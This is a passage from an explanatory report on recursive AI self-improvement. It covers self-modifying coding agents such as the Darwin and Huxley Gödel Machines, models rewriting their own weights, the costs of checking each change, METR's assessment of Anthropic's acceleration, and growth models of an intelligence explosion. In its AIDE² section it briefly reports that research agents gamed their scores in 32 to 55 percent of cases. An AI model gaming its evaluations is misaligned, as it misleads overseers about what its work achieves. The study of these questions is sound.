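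The obstacle limits what a machine can guarantee about its successor, not how good the successor can be. Engineers can't prove that their own reasoning is consistent, but they still build reliable programs by testing them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system modifies a coding agent's scaffold, meaning the code, tools, memory and instructions that let a model act as an agent. Because the scaffold is a program, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

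1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks an agent from the archive as a parent.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads records of the parent's work on test tasks and proposes an improvement.
4. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more on SWE-bench, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
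6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30 percent and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. As in novelty search, a design that scores badly may later lead to a good one.

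After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they chose the best of several attempts at a task. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so strict hill-climbing would have rejected both.

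Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit damaged every agent that came after it.

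The third row is evidence about whether the system became better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and point out that better performance at tasks doesn't show that the improver got better. In the full system, new agents took over the editing, and the final score was 11 points higher than when the original agent did all the editing. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference on that benchmark.

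This is real but indirect evidence of a better improver. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. The agent that carried out the edits was the only part of the improver that could change. The model's weights, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and o1 proposed the changes throughout.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks and the starting agent 19 percent. When the researchers changed the model for the agent evolved on Polyglot, it scored only about one point higher than its starting agent.

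### A good agent can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a better coder is also a better ancestor. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it is no help. They compared three systems, including an earlier one called SICA:

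| System | What it uses to judge a parent | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scores of the agent and its descendants | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. An agent's own score therefore accounted for between 8 and 20 percent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

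The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects which agent to build on by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and each of its three children solves 20. Agent B solves only 24, but each of its three children solves 30. The pooled success rate is 90/240, or 37.5 percent, for A and 114/240, or 47.5 percent, for B. The system is therefore more likely to build on B, even though A itself solves more tasks.

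The comparison favors pooling, because pooling uses some descendants to predict others. Wang and colleagues reduced this advantage by leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant. Each correlation also comes from a different system's family tree, so the conditions weren't identical.

With 800 task attempts each, the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40 to 56.7 percent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a much clearer advantage in computer time, using 517 processor-hours compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, partly because it stops testing unpromising agents early and runs more of its work in parallel.

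Again the scaffold changed while the model's weights and the search method stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent with strong descendants as good at self-improvement, but descendants also inherit their ancestor's useful features, so the child of a strong coder can score well even if the parent made a poor edit. To separate an agent's skill at making improvements from the features its descendants inherit, researchers have to give different agents the same program to improve.

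### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, ran such a test in 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a small model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets a higher grade. The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so no version can raise its grade just by spending more.

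Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two and four rewrites passed in two more runs. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also keeps its instructions short, whereas the original agent's instructions grew with every attempt.

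The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four sets of tasks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set, it gamed its score in 32 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the original agent.

During the main run, the improver was always the human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and neither model's weights changed. So the run shows that an AI system can make a better research agent, but not that the new agent is better at making the next one.

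To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They took the agent accepted at step 47 and had two improvers work on copies of it for 50 steps. One improver was that same agent, and the other was the human-designed one. Each had three runs:

| Improver | Average final grade | Steps to get close to the final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from step 47 | 0.780 | About 20 |
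| Human-designed agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The new agent may have been faster, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and they judged more runs too expensive. A tie with an agent that took two years to develop is still a good result, and the test doesn't show how much better the new agent was than the simple one it started from. But it gives no sign that the loop had begun to speed itself up.

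### Direct comparisons of improvers

Other experiments have produced better improvers, though in narrow settings. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it into one program, which the system can edit in full. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) summarises two of its tests. In one, the system designed rewards for a four-legged robot and scored 0.372 when the improver could change itself and 0.213 when it couldn't. In the other, the researchers froze the evolved improvers and gave them the new task of improving an agent that marks olympiad-level mathematics. The evolved improvers achieved a gain of 0.630, and the original improver achieved none.

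*RSIFlow* (2026) compares five successive versions of an improver by having each modify the same starting agent. The weakest and strongest effects are in different subjects:

| Version of the improver | Coding | Tool use | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| First | 48.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Second | 46.3 | 31.2 | 45.0 |
| Third | 67.9 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
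| Fourth | 67.1 | 31.8 | 50.6 |
| Fifth | 68.9 | 30.8 | 54.1 |

The last version is clearly better than the first at making improvements in coding and question answering. But nearly all the coding gain came in one jump at the third version, and there was hardly any gain for tool use. An intelligence explosion needs a long series of such gains, and five versions are too few to establish a trend. In their survey of the field, Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that, in limited settings, systems have become better at producing later updates, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

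### Models that edit their own weights

None of these systems changes the model itself, which limits how much a better scaffold can improve them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights change some of them directly, without training. In each session, the model could read its weights, write code to change them, and run itself up to 20 times to test the result on mathematics problems.

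One kind of edit weakens a particular signal inside the network. If W is a table of weights and u is a direction in the network's internal activity, the edit replaces W with:

W − αuuᵀW

For example, setting α to 0.3 weakens W's contribution in direction u by 30 percent and leaves everything else unchanged. Finding a direction that matters is harder than making this edit.

The original model solved 57.2 percent of 490 new problems. In each of the eight sessions in the main series, the model could withdraw its edit after a final check on reserved problems, and it withdrew five. The edit from the second session raised accuracy to 61.3 percent, and the edit from the eighth raised it to 63.8 percent. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and part of the gain came from finishing more answers.

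Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. This suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before it can edit itself safely, but the evidence comes from only one family.

Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, and the unedited model always did the editing. They describe accuracy as only rising over the sessions, but no edit built on the one before, so the experiment doesn't test whether an edited model is a better editor. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) has the edited model write the next edit to its own weights. The network's layout and the tests stay fixed, as they do in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

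### What it costs to check each change

Testing avoids the search for proofs, but it is expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers spent about $350 to run one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing each of those on 60 tasks would account for roughly $14,000 of the $22,000 total cost.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this cost across several methods, using two models and 194 programming and computer tasks. The agents did the tasks in order and could learn only from those they had finished. The researchers counted the tokens that went into the tasks and those that went into improving the agent. As a simple comparison, they had one agent keep a page or two of notes on its failures, with no testing of the notes. These are results for one of the models on a set of 89 tasks:

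| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks | Tokens for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| Notes on failures | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |
| Meta-Harness, which rewrites the scaffold | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| EvoSkill, which writes reusable skills | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |

With the notes, the system solved eight more tasks than with no learning, using about 3.6 million extra tokens per additional task. With Meta-Harness, it solved seven more, using about 82 million per additional task. In all four combinations of model and task set, the notes worked at least as well as the three elaborate methods in the study, and used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. Those three methods used between 75 and 94 percent of their improvement tokens to check changes. EvoSkill used more tokens to retest its old versions than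 to do the 89 tasks.

These short sets of tasks favour cheap methods. A company that used a better scaffold for millions of tasks would spend very little per task on finding it, but the scaffold would still have to beat the notes. An earlier study, *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), also found that automatically designed agents rarely improved performance enough to justify their cost. Both studies measured success at tasks, but neither tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements.

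Checking also gets more expensive as improvements get smaller, because luck can hide a small gain. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half their tasks, and a developer wants the difference between them to be twice its standard error:

| True gain | Tasks needed for each version | Cost at $350 per 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | $1,200 |
| 5 points | 800 | $4,700 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | $117,000 |

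Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it. Giving both versions the same tasks lowers that number, but it still quadruples when the gain halves. A loop that has already found the large improvements must therefore run more tasks to confirm each small one, or accept more changes that don't help. Srikanth and colleagues warn that wrongly accepting one change can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction, because every later rewrite builds on it.

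One response is to test less. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called ELITE that makes several variants of an agent, reads their code, and combines the parts that seem compatible. It checks that the new agent runs but doesn't use task scores to choose what to keep. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that ELITE raised an agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent but took about nine times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3 percent but took about three times as long. ELITE also changes only the scaffold, and these scores measure coding rather than skill at making improvements. The method relies on the model recognising good changes by reading the code, which is harder when a change's effects only show up when the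 agent runs.

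## How much of AI research AI now does

Building a frontier model involves much more than improving one agent's scaffold. Researchers choose questions, write code, run experiments, judge the results and decide which ideas go into the next large training run. AI now does most of the coding at the leading companies and a growing share of the experiments, but people still do most of the rest.

The evidence on how much AI research AI now does varies in quality. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are easy to collect but have sometimes been badly wrong. Tests on fixed tasks are more objective, but the tasks are usually tidier than real research. The most direct evidence is how fast a company's models improve, but estimating how much of that improvement is due to AI takes a lot of guesswork.

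### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to figures in a note by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), code output per person also rose, to 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

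Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. AI can also take more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, open-source developers' finished changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench solutions written by recent agents.

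Many of Anthropic's employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested it on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

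### Running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its human researchers worked. That figure measures effort, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than such figures.

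OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated that in October the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

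The time this saves depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

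An agent is hardly worth using for such a task if it fails three times out of four, but very useful if it fails only one time in five. Agents also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

Controlled tests show large gains on tasks with a clear score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours and one of two Claude models to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. METR assigned the models at random, so the better results can't be due to better researchers choosing the newer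 one. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) warned that many tests of AI research ability have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for eight or 40 hours. The test problems are also often simpler than frontier research. An agent may be able to improve a textbook training program, which has many obvious flaws, but not one that experts have spent years improving.

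Public contests provide some evidence that doesn't depend on companies' own data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss in as little time as possible. The records and the changes behind them are public, so METR has been able to classify the contributions of humans and agents. Ideas from the contest can be useful elsewhere. One example is Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights, which a human invented. But the contest sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, so it tests only part of a researcher's job.

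In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, agents can make substantial progress when a problem has a clear score. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment, the agents that closed 97 percent of the gap came up with the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

### Judging results and choosing what to do next

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

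These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If one research decision in ten is a bad one, a model with these success rates would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

The model would beat the researcher overall only if about two-thirds of the researcher's choices were bad. It could still be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher could tell when to follow its advice.

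People also make the most expensive decisions, where a mistake can waste a large training run. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up a great deal even if models never develop good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most of the work in between consists of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That may be how researchers spend their time, but the routine work doesn't necessarily produce most of the progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain. Even if AI did nearly all the routine work, the pace of such breakthroughs could still depend on people.

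### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to be cautious about such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, and people have more practice with them, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and how it divided up the answers.

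Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's own survey, also from May, people reported working three times as fast with AI but thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend ten minutes using AI to make an unnecessary chart that would have taken a day by hand.

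Kwa tried to work out the gain from the amount of code instead. The simplest version of the model assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, the multiplier is 3.2.

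Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't do this easily, researchers would move their time away from coding, and AI would have to speed up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. If it can, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup would be enough.

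The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the code. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, useful output has risen only 4.4-fold, and in a version of the model that separates routine from important code, the gain is about twofold. People may also write code they don't need because using AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold, although others at METR disagree with the analysis.

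A company whose researchers work 2.5 times as fast doesn't make progress 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also take compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed this rough formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With no extra compute, researchers who worked 2.5 times as fast would make research go 1.7 times as fast. Doubling its speed would take about 3.5 times as much labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt describes a fourfold gain as AI helping as much as if every employee, without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold gain.

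### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for 11 weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

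METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument, which METR acknowledges isn't ideal.

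The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated how much faster the score had risen since October 2025 than before:

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

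*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates Anthropic's rate of progress at about 1.7 times its earlier rate, or 1.9 times when more unreleased models are included. The higher estimate means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. From all the evidence, including what it could not publish, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

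METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI is responsible for a majority of it, perhaps 80 percent, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speedup came from AI, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

With the 1.4 figure, it would be 1.3 times. Either number would mean AI is contributing a lot to AI research, but they have quite different implications for how close the process is to running by itself.

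AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR about "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its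 progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### Does doubling progress take ten times the labour?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the evidence that Anthropic removed. The argument has three steps:

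1. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside growth in training compute. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Labour is only one input to better methods, because researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold.
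3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

The first step is sound arithmetic. Suppose better methods and training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four while compute still adds one means that methods must add three. The required speedup is smaller if methods used to account for more of the progress:

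| Share of earlier progress from better methods | Speedup in methods needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times |
| 100% | 2 times |

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years suggests that the figure for Anthropic is in the lower half of Cotra's range. The increase in labour needed in the second step also depends on the starting point. If AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and methods previously accounted for half of progress, the increase needed falls from ninefold to about sixfold. If the speedup is 1.3 times, it falls to less than threefold.

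The second step depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic had. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles research speed, whereas labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to do so without more compute. Taking experiment compute into account, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent.

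Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do but doesn't measure what it did. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, the acceleration needed both AI and the extra chips, so it is also unclear how to divide the credit between them. In Cotra's argument, if compute and labour have equal weights, having twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided halves the labour needed.

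The third step is the hardest to put a number on. A simple version of the calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, that returns to research are 1, and that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Take a company whose methods have been improving twice as fast for six months:

1. At the old pace, efficiency would have risen about 1.73-fold in that time. At the new pace, it has risen threefold.
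2. With returns of 1, ideas get harder to find in proportion to efficiency, so each further gain takes 3/1.73, or 1.73, times as much research as it otherwise would.
3. Improving twice as fast therefore takes 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, times as much research.
4. Squaring this gives 12 times as much labour.

The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Time at the new pace | Labour needed if methods improve twice as fast | Labour needed if they improve three times as fast |
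|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 times | 9 times |
| 3 months | 7 times | 27 times |
| 6 months | 12 times | 81 times |
| 12 months | 36 times | 729 times |

Cotra's tenfold figure matches the first column after about five months. The second column soon reaches numbers that nobody at Anthropic reports, so some of the assumptions behind it must be wrong. Methods may have improved at less than three times the old rate, experiment compute may have grown faster, or returns to research may be higher than 1. With returns of 2, for example, improving methods twice as fast for six months takes seven times the labour rather than 12.

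Informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12-fold, give Cotra some support. But these are self-reports, and the earlier fourfold figure was probably too high. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 covers only the gain from coding and dates from a few months earlier, so it doesn't contradict a tenfold gain by November, though the gain would have had to rise very quickly. Cotra is right that if AI caused most of the acceleration and experiment compute stayed on trend, researchers must have sped up by more than the company's overall progress did. A tenfold gain is possible, but the public evidence is also consistent with a gain as low as threefold.

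### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI research but expects much of the gain to be lost. In his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction increases as companies add more agents and compute.

Lambert builds on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. As evidence, Lambert quotes a passage that cites the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since their number also depends on the law and on what companies choose to keep secret. Discoveries can also get harder without slowing total progress, as happened with computer chips.

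Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and in the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few percent without making the model worse at something else. Researchers had similar hopes for AutoML, a set of methods from the late 2010s for automatically choosing a network's design and settings, but Lambert says it never changed researchers' jobs.

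METR's findings don't settle whether Lambert is right. They point to real acceleration, contrary to his prediction, but METR measured it on well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expects agents to do well. Anthropic's tests of research judgement fit his view better, because models rarely improved on a choice that was already strong. If Lambert is right, benchmark scores should increasingly overstate how useful models are in practice.

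Another source of loss is repetition. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so adding more of them brings less and less. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ideas and each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked:

| Agents | Different ideas tried, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 adds 53 ideas, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 37, at ten times the cost. Real agents would do worse if they all favoured the same few ideas, and better if they shared their plans, as Anthropic's alignment agents shared their findings. People also have to direct the agents. Lambert thinks a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents that assign work to other agents might ease this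 problem, but they would need the kind of judgement that models still score poorly on.

Lambert also expects people to keep control of the largest budgets. Agents have mostly worked on local improvements that use less than $1 million of computing a day, and companies are unlikely to let them spend billions without supervision. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, and a company could give its agents more control if their decisions turned out to be better than its managers'.

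## When self-improvement would keep accelerating

Lambert's frictions make each improvement harder, but a more capable AI system can do more research. Economists have a standard model for working out which effect is stronger. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly steady even though the number of researchers kept rising.

### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

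dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

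Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows, because A^β keeps rising while L^λ stays constant. To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times each time L doubles, so λ/β is the returns to research, *r*.

Now suppose AI systems can do all the research, and a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, to run them. If their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. With suitable units, L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes:

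growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^λ / A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 2. When efficiency doubles, new ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate to 71 percent of what it was, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the rate. Together these make growth 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 71 percent as long.

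If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.5 (β = 2) | *r* = 1 (β = 1) | *r* = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

In the first column, progress never stops, but efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. In the last column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, so some part of the model has to fail before then.

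How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the previous one instead of 71 percent.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) run the same calculation with estimates from three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. In their model, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months, and efficiency would become infinite less than two months later.

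A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1, which would mean no acceleration.

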